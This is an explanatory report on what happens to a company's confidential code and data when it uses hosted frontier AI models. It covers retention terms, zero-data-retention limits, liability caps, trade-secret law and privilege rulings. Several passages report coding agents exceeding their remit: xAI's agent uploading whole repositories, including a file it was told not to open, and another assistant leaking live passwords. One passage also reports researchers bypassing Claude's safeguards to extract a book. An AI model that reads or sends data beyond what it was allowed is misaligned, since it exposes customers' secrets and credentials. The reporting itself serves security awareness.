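# Using Frontier AI Models on Secret Code and Data: What Protects the Customer, and the Risk of Pooled Secrets

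## What leaves a company when it uses a hosted AI model

Most companies that use the strongest AI models do so over the internet. An employee or a program sends text and files, called the prompt, to the provider, the company that serves the model. The provider's computers run the model on the prompt, a step called inference, and send back an answer, called the output. Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time, rarely publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with enough hardware run it. So a firm that wants such a model to work on its source code, designs or accounts normally has to send them to machines it does not control.

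The best-known early case was at Samsung. In the spring of 2023, its semiconductor division let engineers use OpenAI's ChatGPT. Within weeks, the Korean press reported that employees had pasted in confidential source code and, on one occasion, the record of an internal meeting. That May, Samsung banned such tools on company devices, saying it could not easily retrieve or delete data sent to outside servers. In 2025, Cyberhaven, which sells software for tracking corporate data, reported that it classified about a third of the data employees put into AI tools as sensitive, up from about a tenth two years before. Cyberhaven's customers are not a random sample of firms, so the increase is probably more informative than the exact share.

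Samsung's engineers chose what they pasted. Many firms now use coding agents, programs in which a model opens files and runs commands until a software task is done, so the software chooses most of what is sent.

### The three parties

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, distinguishes three parties in hosted inference. The model owner built the model and owns its weights. The data owner supplies the input and receives the output. The service provider runs the hardware. One company often fills two of these roles, but a developer that serves its own model may still rent the machines from a cloud company.

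The company that processes a customer's data depends on the service the customer uses, and may not be the model's developer. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic processes the data of customers who use its own API or reach Claude through Microsoft's Foundry service. On Amazon's Bedrock service, Amazon processes the data. Google Cloud offers one version of Claude managed by Anthropic and another managed by Google.

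### One bug fix, step by step

Brackwell, an invented firm, makes controllers for industrial pumps. It keeps its control software in a private repository, which stores the files and a record of every past change. A test has begun to fail, and an engineer asks a coding agent to find out why.

The agent program runs on the engineer's laptop and sends requests to a model hosted elsewhere. The first request carries the engineer's question and the agent's standing instructions. The model replies with a call to open the test file, and the program sends back the contents. The next reply calls for the timing routine that the test uses, and the program sends that too. Then the program runs the test and sends the output, including error messages, file paths and perhaps the name of the customer whose pump showed the fault. Between steps the model writes notes on what it has found. These may be the most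 revealing part of the session, since they explain in plain English what the code does.

Mesh Intelligence's *Who Reads Your Prompts*, a blog comparison of providers' terms, describes an agent's prompt as a running transcript that the agent resends in full to the provider on every turn. By the twentieth turn, a single request can contain every file the agent has opened.

Passwords can leave the company the same way. Developers often keep the keys to databases and cloud accounts in configuration files next to the code. A survey cited in *Agent Authenticator* (2026) found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on the public part of GitHub, the code-hosting site, in 2025. That figure counts published secrets, not those sent to AI models, but it suggests how often credentials sit in files that an agent may open. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a credential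 can also enter the model's context when a program prints it, even if the agent never reads a file containing it, and that existing secret detectors do not cover this channel. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, described a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file, so it read the whole machine's variables and leaked live passwords.

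Brackwell can change a database password that has left the company, but not its method of controlling pumps. *Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code* (2026) distinguishes these two kinds of secret and looks for a way to send less of the second. In its set-up, a small model on the firm's own machine repairs the code and sends written questions to a stronger remote model, which has no access to the repository. The remote provider still sees every question, so the paper counts the private names in each one and measures its overlap with private code.

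So far, only what the agent opened, ran or wrote has left the company, but xAI's coding agent sent far more. In *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, cereblab (2026) recorded the agent's traffic on test repositories containing fake secrets. The agent sent a file of passwords without blanking them out. Over a separate channel, it uploaded the entire repository, including a file that the prompt had told it not to open. It also uploaded the repository's history, which still contains passwords that engineers have since deleted. With a 12-gigabyte repository, the agent sent 192 kilobytes to the model, while the separate uploads had passed 5 gigabytes and were still running when the researcher stopped recording. Turning off the setting that lets xAI use data to improve its models did not stop the uploads.

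xAI then switched the uploads off from its own servers, and Elon Musk promised to delete everything that users had sent. cereblab's recordings prove that the code went out and that xAI stored it; they do not show that anyone read it or trained on it. As Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) noted, it was also unclear how customers could verify the deletion. Grok Build was the outlier in the researcher's comparison of tools. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex sent no copy of the repository, only the files they opened, while the test of Google's Gemini tool was incomplete.

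The whole repository leaves the company by design when Claude Code runs in a web browser. The service clones it to a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*.

### The machines on the way

Brackwell's request passes through at least three machines. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for confidential model serving, distinguishes the client on the user's side, a gateway that reads the request's metadata and routes it, and an inference node that processes the prompt in plaintext. Real services can add more. OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare as a subcontractor, and Cloudflare's service decrypts requests sent to OpenAI's US and European regional addresses. A broker such as OpenRouter, which resells access to many providers' models, decrypts each request and forwards it to the provider that will answer it.

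Security engineers distinguish between data in transit (moving over a network), data at rest (stored on a disk), and data in use (in memory while a program works on it). Data in transit and data at rest are routinely encrypted. Claude Code encrypts its traffic with TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, and Anthropic encrypts its disks. Neither measure prevents the provider from reading the data, because the provider or its subcontractor is the other end of the TLS connection, and disk encryption protects against someone who steals a disk but not against the company that holds the key. Some cloud companies let the customer control and revoke that key, but this helps only with stored copies, and data in use is still readable on the inference node.

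### Where copies can remain

How long a copy lasts is a matter of contract. The places where one can remain are fairly constant, and for Brackwell's session they look like this:

| Place | What it can hold | Whose machine |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcript | The full conversation, which Claude Code saves unencrypted by default | Brackwell's laptop |
| Abuse-monitoring logs | Prompts, outputs and the verdicts of automated classifiers | The provider's |
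| Application state | Saved conversations, uploaded files, working files in a hosted container | The provider's |
| Prompt cache | Numbers the model computed from the transcript | The provider's GPU machines |
| Feedback report | The whole conversation, code included, if the engineer submits one | The provider's |
| Connected tools | Whatever the agent sends to a search engine, issue tracker or other service | A third party's |

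OpenAI writes the abuse-monitoring logs by default, and a customer needs its approval to keep content out of them. What is stored as application state depends on which features the engineer uses. For example, Anthropic stores uploaded files even for a customer with a zero-data-retention agreement (a commitment not to keep prompts and outputs), because the agreement does not cover them.

Because every turn resends the transcript, providers keep a prompt cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for the part it has already processed. These results are arrays of numbers, but *OpenPcc* cites research showing that a user's prompt can be reconstructed from them if they are cached unencrypted. OpenAI may store them encrypted on the GPU machines, and Anthropic holds them in memory until the cache expires.

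Connected tools can spread a company's secrets the furthest. *PixelLeak*, published by the security vendor Glow in September 2026, counted more than 13,000 internal images on public GitHub pages, from developers at over 300 organizations. Coding agents had posted them as screenshots of work they were submitting for review, so the leak did not require a breach at any AI provider.

### Why the provider's machine has to see the plaintext

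A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers. In each layer, the processor multiplies a list by a large table of weights, applies a simple function to the result and passes it to the next layer. Ordinary hardware cannot do that multiplication without the actual values of both the list and the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore conclude that inference needs full access to the inputs, the outputs and the weights.

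Homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, is the exception in principle, but it is still far too slow for this work. In September 2026, Fan, Chen and colleagues, in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...*, needed 366 seconds on one data-centre GPU to process an encrypted input of 128 tokens, about a hundred words, with a model of 8 billion weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Two months later, You, Yang and colleagues, in *TurboFHE*, cut the time for an input of that length to 85 seconds on one GPU and 21.6 seconds on eight. Those times cover only reading the input, not generating the answer.

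### Who might read it

Brackwell's code is therefore in plaintext on someone else's machine at least briefly, and often for longer in a log. Five groups might read it.

- The provider's staff. Mesh Intelligence found in April 2026 that a human reviewer may read a prompt that an automated check has flagged at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, while Amazon's checks on Bedrock were fully automated.
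- The staff of a cloud company whose machines the provider rents. *OpenPcc* notes that the host can inspect the memory of the virtual machine on which the service runs.
- Outside intruders who break into the provider, its subcontractors or a connected tool.
- Courts and governments. In 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright suit to which Brackwell, had it been a customer, would have been a stranger.
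- Other customers, if the provider trains a later model on the code and that model repeats a piece of it.

Business customers can keep their data out of training mostly by using the right account. Under their commercial terms, OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on what customers send unless the customer agrees. Anthropic's consumer plans have a setting that permits training, which also covers Claude Code when it is used from a consumer account. An engineer at Brackwell who signs in with a personal subscription therefore puts the firm's code under consumer terms, even if the firm has signed a commercial agreement.

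### The two-sided problem

Brackwell could shut out nearly all of these readers by running the model on its own machines. It can do that today with an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, but it would have to give up the frontier model it wanted. The developer of a closed model has its own reason to object to running it on a customer's machines, because anyone who holds the weights can run the model and a leaked copy cannot be recalled. A leak can be a security risk as well as a commercial one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that recommends, for models with dangerous capabilities, security strong enough to withstand theft by states.

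The customer will not hand over its data and the developer will not hand over its weights, but inference needs both in one place. Even if homomorphic encryption were fast, its present form would protect only the customer. Fan and colleagues' system hides the prompt from the server but keeps the weights there in plaintext, so the developer could not safely run it on Brackwell's machines. The main technical attempt to protect both sides is the trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a computation even from the machine's operator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it optional but beneficial for the customer to be able to check which program is handling its data and that the program saves no copy. Without that check, they write, the data may still be safe, but the customer has to rely on the model owner's assurance.

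## What provider contracts promise about customer data

For most customers, the provider's assurance is a contract. A firm like Brackwell opens a business account and accepts the provider's standard terms, which refer to other documents on security, personal data and permitted use. Details such as how many days the provider keeps logs are often on help pages that it can rewrite. The large developers make much the same promises and differ mainly in the exceptions.

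### Training on customer data

The business terms that stop OpenAI and Anthropic from training on customer data differ in wording. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 lets the company use customer content only to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, unless the customer explicitly agrees to other uses. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar Anthropic from training models on customer content. Google promises in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* not to train or fine-tune any model on a customer's data without prior permission or instruction.

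These clauses protect the customer against memorization. Training adjusts a model's weights to predict its training text, and some passages end up stored in the weights almost word for word. Another user can then extract them. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried this on four commercial models with only ordinary user access. They recovered about 77 percent of the first Harry Potter novel nearly verbatim from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70 percent from Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced about 96 percent of one book after they bypassed its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 reproduced about 4 percent.

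A famous novel turns up many times in training data, and repetition makes memorization more likely. Brackwell's timing routine would probably appear once, so a model would be much less likely to repeat it. But if one did, the damage would be hard to undo, because a developer has no reliable way to remove one file from a trained model.

Under a separate rule for feedback, Anthropic may use what a customer submits without any obligation to the customer. It keeps the data attached to a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a bug report for five years, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* A bug report from a coding agent can include the whole conversation, so Brackwell has good reason to tell its engineers not to send bug reports.

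### How long a copy lasts

A provider that is barred from training on prompts can still store them, mostly for misuse monitoring, which is automated or human review to detect harmful use. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. It keeps them longer if a law or court order requires it, or if it considers this reasonably necessary to protect its services or a third party.

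Anthropic also deletes what API customers send and receive within 30 days. (The API is the interface through which a customer's programs call the model.) If a classifier flags a conversation as breaking the usage policy, Anthropic can keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a stricter default of retaining no prompts or outputs except with its most capable models. A cautious customer would plan for 30 days of retention. If a firm oversees its employees' use of Claude through Anthropic's Compliance API, Anthropic stores transcripts of Claude Code sessions run on employees' machines for six years unless the firm has set its own limit.

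Buying the same model from a cloud company can change who holds the customer's data. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon's cloud division keeps a separate account for each model developer on its Bedrock service, copies the developer's model into it, and gives the developer no access. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that Bedrock generally does not store prompts and outputs, share them with developers or train on them. The newest models are an exception, since under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 may be kept for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may read what a classifier flags. Mesh Intelligence's April 2026 finding that Bedrock's checks were fully automated therefore no longer applies to the whole service.

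Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on similar terms. *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025), a Microsoft employee's answer on the company's support forum, gave a retention period of up to 30 days and said that OpenAI could not see the data. Mesh Intelligence noticed that Microsoft dropped the 30-day figure when it rewrote its privacy documentation in October 2025, so a customer that depends on that limit should get it in writing.

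| Service | Terms as of | Who holds any copy | Default retention of prompts and outputs | Route to zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Autumn 2026 | OpenAI | Up to 30 days in abuse logs | OpenAI's approval |
| Anthropic API | December 2026 | Anthropic | Up to 30 days; flagged content up to 2 years | Anthropic's approval, with separate rules for its strongest models |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | October 2026 | Google | Prompt logs for some customers; caches for up to 24 hours | Exemption from logging, plus several settings |
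| Claude on Bedrock (AWS) | 2026 | AWS | None for most models; up to 30 days for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | A retention setting, where the model permits it |
| OpenAI models on Azure (Singh) | February 2025 | Microsoft | Up to 30 days | Microsoft's approval |

### Where zero data retention stops

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises zero data retention (ZDR) customers that it will not keep their prompts or responses after processing a request, and will not make them available to its staff. Only some customers can get ZDR, and it does not cover everything.

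Customers have to apply. OpenAI holds approved customers responsible for their users' compliance with its policies. Anthropic approves one organization at a time, so a subsidiary with its own account needs its own approval. For OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, an answer on Microsoft Learn describes a limited-access programme, typically open only to customers with a managed enterprise agreement. OpenAI also offers a weaker option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps customer content out of the abuse logs but still allows features that store data to do so.

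Even for an approved customer, ZDR covers only some functions of the service. In OpenAI's list of endpoints (the separate addresses through which programs reach each function), ordinary requests for an answer are eligible, but uploaded files, vector stores (searchable indexes of a customer's documents), hosted agents, saved conversations, fine-tuning jobs and batches (bulk jobs that OpenAI runs later) are not. Most of these functions are excluded because they work only if OpenAI stores data. It cannot search a customer's index, for example, without keeping the index. But the stored copies can last a long time. An uploaded file stays until someone deletes it or it expires, and a vector store remains on OpenAI's servers for 30 days after the customer deletes it.

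Anthropic's exclusions are similar. It keeps batches for 29 days and data from its hosted code-execution containers for up to 30 days. Anthropic warns that its API will not necessarily block a feature that ZDR excludes, so a customer can use one without realizing that ZDR doesn't cover it. Anthropic's arrangement for medical records is stricter, and in most cases a request that uses an excluded feature fails with an error.

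Google Cloud customers have to change settings to get zero data retention. Some also need an exemption from abuse logging, which they can request, according to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*. By default, Google caches data for up to 24 hours, encrypted on disk for some models, and one of its interfaces saves whole conversations unless the customer turns this off in the request. If a customer lets the model use Google Search, Google stores the resulting queries for up to three days, and with Google Maps the period is 30 days. Customers who use these features cannot turn off the storage. CodeMender, Google's agent for finding and fixing security flaws, can hold pieces of source code for up to seven days during a scan and deletes them within seconds of finishing.

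Some data can also remain after a fully eligible request:

- OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material, which the law obliges it to report. It keeps any image its classifier flags for manual review, even under ZDR, so a false alarm would put an innocent image in front of a person.
- Anthropic keeps the verdicts of its safety classifiers. If they flag a session, it may also keep the prompts and outputs for up to two years.
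- OpenAI's prompt cache can last for up to 24 hours.
- Outside tools apply their own retention rules to whatever the agent sends them.

The strongest models are increasingly an exception to zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for its Fable and Mythos models unless it authorizes otherwise or the customer joins a newer scheme, and OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from particular models for particular customers.

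Suppose Brackwell obtains ZDR from Anthropic and its engineer returns to the failing pump test. If the engineer uses a key from the firm's commercial API account, ZDR covers Claude Code's ordinary requests and the files in them. If the engineer signs in through the firm's Claude Enterprise plan, Brackwell needs a second arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, that arrangement is available only to qualified accounts and applies only on Anthropic's own platform, not when the model runs on another company's cloud.

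The engineer then uploads the pump's design manual through the file service, and Anthropic stores it until someone deletes it or it expires. A colleague queues 400 old test failures as an overnight batch, which the service either keeps for 29 days or, under the newer scheme, refuses to run. The agent looks up a chip's data sheet with the current version of the web search tool, which falls outside ZDR by default because it runs code in a container to filter the results. The agent posts its conclusion to an issue tracker run by another company. Because the code controls industrial equipment and the bug involves security, a misuse classifier could plausibly mistake the repair for an attack, and Anthropic may then keep that session for two years.

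None of these steps breaks the contract, so Brackwell would have to block them itself by limiting which features its API keys can use and which tools its agents can call.

### Location and subcontractors

A data residency commitment specifies where a provider will store or process customer data. Eligible OpenAI customers can choose the region where their content is stored, and pay 10 percent more to do so with models released since March 2026. OpenAI also runs its models locally in the United States and Europe, and a few of them in the United Arab Emirates. In other regions, such as Japan, it stores content locally but may process prompts elsewhere. The commitment does not cover account data, usage statistics or billing records. Microsoft's global deployments can also process prompts in another region, and an answer on Microsoft Learn advises customers with strict residency rules to avoid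 them.

Data residency helps a firm whose regulator or customers require data to stay in a particular location, but it does not reduce the number of provider staff who could read the data.

Subcontractors add to that number. In the data processing addendum that OpenAI (2025) updated in December, the customer gives general consent to the subcontractors on a published list. OpenAI may announce an addition in a blog post, and emails only customers who subscribe to notices. A customer then has 30 days to object. If the two sides find no solution, either may end the affected service, and OpenAI refunds prepaid fees. In its *Security measures*, OpenAI commits to assess its suppliers and to require them by written contract to protect customer data. It also remains liable for its subcontractors' conduct, within the limits on its own liability.

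The addendum defines customer data as personal data, so it leaves out trade secrets that contain none. If Brackwell's error log contains the name of a customer's technician, the addendum entitles Brackwell to prompt notice when someone steals the log. Brackwell has no such right under the addendum for its pump-timing routine, which identifies no one. For the routine, Brackwell depends on the general duties of security and confidentiality in the main agreement.

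### What a customer can check

Providers mostly offer audits as evidence that they keep their promises. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* lists a SOC 2 Type 2 examination, in which an independent auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. OpenAI also holds certificates for international standards, including ISO 27001 on managing information security. Under the 2025 agreement, a customer may ask for the latest audit report once a year and must keep it confidential. An auditor who samples access records may well discover that former employees could still log in, but Brackwell cannot learn from the report whether OpenAI erased a particular request.

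The personal-data addendum also lets a customer inspect OpenAI's compliance, to the extent that data protection law requires it. The customer pays for the inspection, can do only one a year, and may have to accept a summary of the audit reports instead.

Customers can check their own settings. Anthropic shows the retention period on the account's privacy page, and Google Cloud customers can query whether caching is on. On Bedrock, AWS warns that telling the service not to store a response does not guarantee zero retention, so a customer that needs the guarantee has to set the retention mode to "none". These checks are worth making because there are so many defaults, but they only confirm which instruction the provider has received, not whether the provider follows it.

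### What a customer can recover

If a provider leaks Brackwell's code, the contract limits what Brackwell can claim. Anthropic's commercial terms exclude lost profits and other indirect losses, and cap the rest at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. The only exception is for indemnities, which are promises to cover claims that third parties bring against the other side. Anthropic's indemnity covers third parties' intellectual property claims, so the cap still applies to a customer's own loss from a leak.

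OpenAI's 2025 agreement is somewhat more generous because it lets customers claim indirect losses, including lost profits, if OpenAI breaches its security or confidentiality duties. The agreement still caps OpenAI's total liability at twelve months' payments, except in cases such as gross negligence or wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, records the same exceptions in OpenAI's terms dated 1 January 2026 (*Exceptions to aggregate liability cap*, 2026).

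If Brackwell spent $60,000 a year on a model and lost $5 million in sales after a competitor obtained its control method, it could not claim the lost sales under Anthropic's standard terms, only direct costs up to $60,000. Under OpenAI's standard terms, it could claim the lost sales but would recover at most $60,000 unless it could prove gross negligence or worse. In either case, it would first have to show that the leak came from the provider and not from a laptop, a supplier or a former employee.

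Both companies send most disputes to private arbitration. Both sets of terms allow for an order to stop further disclosure, though no order can make a published method secret again. New features can carry even less protection. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services and warns that they have not gone through the same security measures and audits. Large customers can negotiate better terms. According to Mesh Intelligence, enterprise contracts add terms such as audit rights, breach notification and wider indemnities, but these give customers legal recourse rather than stronger handling of their data.

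### The case for and against relying on a contract

For about two decades, companies have kept email, payroll and source code on cloud providers' machines under similar agreements, which combine a promise of confidentiality, an auditor's report and a cap on damages. Brackwell's private repository may already sit on a hosting company's servers, in which case an AI provider is one more company it has to trust. The provider also has a stronger incentive to keep its promises than the damages cap alone would create, because a developer that sells to thousands of businesses would lose far more in cancelled contracts than in damages if customers caught it training on their secrets. A provider that honours ZDR also reduces the harm from later failures, because it keeps no log that someone could steal or subpoena.

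A cloud storage company has little reason to read its customers' files, but an AI provider routinely inspects prompts for misuse and could improve its product by training on them. A contract limits what the provider may do with the data but doesn't remove its access. AWS's *Generative AI data protection with Amazon Bedrock* cautions that terms and conditions may not be sufficient assurance against a model's developer. AWS is selling its own alternative, accounts that developers cannot enter. These accounts are a real barrier between the customer's data and the developer, but AWS owns and operates them, so the customer relies on AWS's promises instead.

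The promises can also change. Anthropic may revise its commercial terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively. Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* reported that customers could use Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock at its launch only if they agreed to share their prompts with Anthropic. AWS has since replaced that condition with retention on its own side.

A provider pays no penalty for a breach that nobody detects. The uploads by xAI's coding agent came to light because they started on a researcher's own machine, where the researcher could record the traffic. Customers cannot detect a copy made inside the provider's data centre this way, because they cannot monitor the network there.

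## Trade secrets, legal privilege and court orders

A contract governs what the provider may do with Brackwell's timing routine, and it also affects what Brackwell can do about anyone else who obtains the routine. A firm can sue a rival or a former employee for taking such a method only while it counts as a trade secret, and the method keeps that status only if the firm guards it. The firm can lose its right to sue by sending the method to an outside provider on the wrong terms, even if nobody there ever reads it.

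### What makes information a trade secret

The main US statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, lets trade secret owners sue in federal court. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out. Owners do not register trade secrets, and protection lasts as long as the information stays secret.

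The EU adopted Directive 2016/943 less than a month after the American act. Under the directive, information is a trade secret if people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it or have easy access to it, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if the person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps, in the circumstances, to keep it secret. The American and EU tests are similar because both follow a 1994 world trade agreement. Member states apply the directive through their own laws, so details vary by country.

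Neither test requires an owner to hide the information from everyone. Firms often show secrets to suppliers and contractors, usually under a confidentiality agreement. The precautions do not have to be perfect either. In 1970 a US appeals court ruled for the chemical company DuPont against photographers who had flown over its half-built plant, holding that DuPont did not have to put a roof over the site. More recently, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025*, another appeals court let a claim over software code proceed because the owner had made its employees sign confidentiality agreements. That court added that which precautions are reasonable depends on the secret and its context.

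### An employee's consumer account

The leading American ruling on secrets typed into an AI tool is *Trinidad v. OpenAI*. Rebecca Trinidad, who had no lawyer, claimed that OpenAI had taken frameworks she developed in conversations with ChatGPT and built products on them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claim on 5 January 2026 because she had described no measures to keep the frameworks secret, and because working on them in ChatGPT had disclosed them to a company with no duty to keep them confidential. Under a 1984 Supreme Court decision, such a disclosure ends the owner's trade secret rights.

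Trinidad replied that OpenAI's terms made her the owner of ChatGPT's output. The court answered that owning information does not make it secret. She also argued that OpenAI had forced unfair terms on her. The court considered this irrelevant because her claim under the statute depended on what she did to protect the information.

The case was weak and the defendant was the provider itself, so the court did not need to decide whether a rival who stole the same frameworks from Trinidad's laptop could also escape liability. The 1984 rule suggests that the rival could. But information that only one company has received and not passed on is hardly "generally known".

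Brackwell's position would be different, because the firm owns the routine and an engineer pastes it. Under the statute, protection depends on the owner's measures to keep the information secret. If Brackwell bans personal accounts, trains its staff and gives them an approved tool, it can argue that the engineer breached a duty by pasting the routine. If managers knew about the habit and did nothing, the firm's position is much closer to Trinidad's. Samsung's semiconductor division had let its engineers use ChatGPT, which would have weakened any argument that they breached a duty.

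Courts do not appear to have decided that question. The closest dispute is in Connecticut, where an employee used Otter.ai to transcribe confidential meetings and the company asked for an injunction to recover the information. 葉's *員工擅自將營業秘密輸入 ChatGPT 法院判恐失保密保護* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of US legal coverage, reported that suit in November and still presented *Trinidad* as the landmark case.

### Business and zero-retention accounts

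A provider that sells to businesses does owe its customer confidentiality. Under the reasoning in *Trinidad*, that duty should lead to a different result, but no reported US ruling has tested this. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Is Your Secret Safe with AI* (2026), considers the risk lower, but not eliminated, under enterprise terms that prohibit training, restrict human review, impose confidentiality and give rights to deletion and audit.

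The most specific judicial guidance comes from *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), an employment lawsuit in which Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell barred both sides from putting each other's confidential documents into an AI tool unless the provider had agreed by contract to certain duties. The provider must not store or use inputs to train its model. It must not disclose them to third parties unless delivering the service requires it and the third party accepts equally strict obligations. It must also let the user delete everything on request, and the user must keep written proof of these terms.

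Brackwell's business account would probably meet the training condition, and OpenAI binds its subcontractors in writing. The condition of deletion on request is harder to meet, because Anthropic may keep a log for two years after a classifier flags a session. But the *Morgan* order concerned documents from a lawsuit, and a firm that does not meet its conditions could still have taken reasonable measures to protect its own secret.

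Feedback is probably the weakest point in a business account's protections. Anthropic may use feedback without any obligation to the customer, so an engineer who attaches a whole coding session to a bug report has arguably disclosed the code on the kind of terms that defeated Trinidad's claim.

No reported ruling addresses a zero-data-retention (ZDR) account either. ZDR should strengthen the owner's case, since the firm can show that it paid attention to where copies remain. An opponent's argument that a firm was careless because it could have had ZDR and did not apply looks weak after the DuPont case, because an owner need not take every available precaution. ZDR does not cover some features, such as file uploads. The general duty of confidentiality still covers those files, and Brackwell is in the same legal position as any other business customer.

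The same reasoning should apply in the EU, although its highest court, the Court of Justice, does not appear to have ruled on a secret sent to an AI provider. A business account under a confidentiality clause looks like a reasonable step, but a consumer account does not. A secret entered in a consumer account might still meet the directive's first condition until a model repeated it to people in the pump business.

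### Lawyers' advice and preparation for a lawsuit

Suppose a customer sues Brackwell over a failed pump, and a manager asks an AI model to summarize the company lawyer's memo on the case. US law protects such material in two ways. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for legal advice. The work product doctrine covers material prepared for litigation, so one side cannot simply demand the other's preparations. On 10 February 2026, two judges reached opposite results about AI tools.

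In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read about 31 documents that a defendant had created with Anthropic's Claude. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to write reports on his possible defence after learning that he was a target of the investigation. His lawyers had not suggested that he do so. FBI agents seized the documents when they searched his home.

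The privilege claim failed for the reason alone that Claude is not a lawyer. Rakoff also found that the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy for users allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Heppner said he had meant to take the results to his lawyers. Rakoff thought this a closer call, but the lawyers had not asked for the work. If they had, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent. The work product claim failed because the documents did not come from the lawyers or show their strategy at the time. Rakoff added in a footnote, which matters to Brackwell's manager, that Heppner had waived privilege over anything his lawyers had told him that he then typed into Claude.

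In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), Sohyon Warner, who had no lawyer, was in a dispute with a former employer, and the company demanded all her material on the use of AI tools in the case. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused. He wrote that the demand came too late and that the material was work product, a protection that people without lawyers may claim. He described AI programs as "tools, not persons", and found that using ChatGPT had not waived the protection, because a waiver of work product requires disclosure to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one.

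Most of the difference between the two rulings comes from the facts and the rules. Patti applied a rule of civil procedure that protects what a party prepares, with or without a lawyer. Rakoff, in a criminal case, followed appeals court decisions that tie the doctrine to lawyers' thinking. Patti did not decide any question of attorney-client privilege, which a client can lose by telling any third party. But *Same Week, Different Frameworks* (Loring, Lee and Ryan, 2026) argues that the two rulings may both be correct on their facts and still rest on incompatible reasoning. Rakoff treated typing into Claude as telling a third party. If Claude is only a tool, it is hard to see why typing into it should by itself end confidentiality, any more than writing the same words in an online word processor would.

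In *Morgan*, Dominguez Braswell agreed with Patti, observing that nearly all electronic communication passes through some company's systems and that nobody thinks Gmail users give up all confidentiality. But her protective order still kept the other side's confidential documents out of ordinary chatbots. A Kansas court went further in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*. Akin's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) explains that the court banned public AI tools for every document exchanged in the case, confidential or not, partly because clawing data back from such a tool is practically impossible.

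These are all trial court decisions, which do not bind other judges, and none settles what happens to privilege in a business account. Herrick's *Navigating Litigation Privilege Risk in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that Rakoff did not address enterprise tools. Confidentiality terms would answer one of his objections, but Claude would still not be a lawyer. Sidley's *Generative AI and Privilege* (2026) warns that even a closed company platform does not make a discussion of legal strategy privileged. The manager's memo began as a privileged document, so the stronger argument for keeping it privileged is that the provider handles it as a cloud email company would. Until a court accepts that argument, Brackwell is safer if its lawyer directs the work and the firm records that instruction.

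### The chats OpenAI had to keep

In December 2023 *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for training models on its articles. It wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence, including any that users deleted. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve them. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* describes this order and the ones that followed.

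According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and every API customer without a ZDR agreement. ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, the version for universities, were exempt, and Wang confirmed the Enterprise exemption at a hearing on 27 May. ZDR requests were unaffected because OpenAI had never stored them. The software developer Simon Willison thought the order put OpenAI at a serious competitive disadvantage, since paying API customers could move to a provider that could still keep its promise to delete their data.

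Some firms probably had data in the preserved logs without knowing it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* points out that employees who used personal accounts for work questions might have put their employers' information under the order. An employer's Enterprise contract would not have protected those chats.

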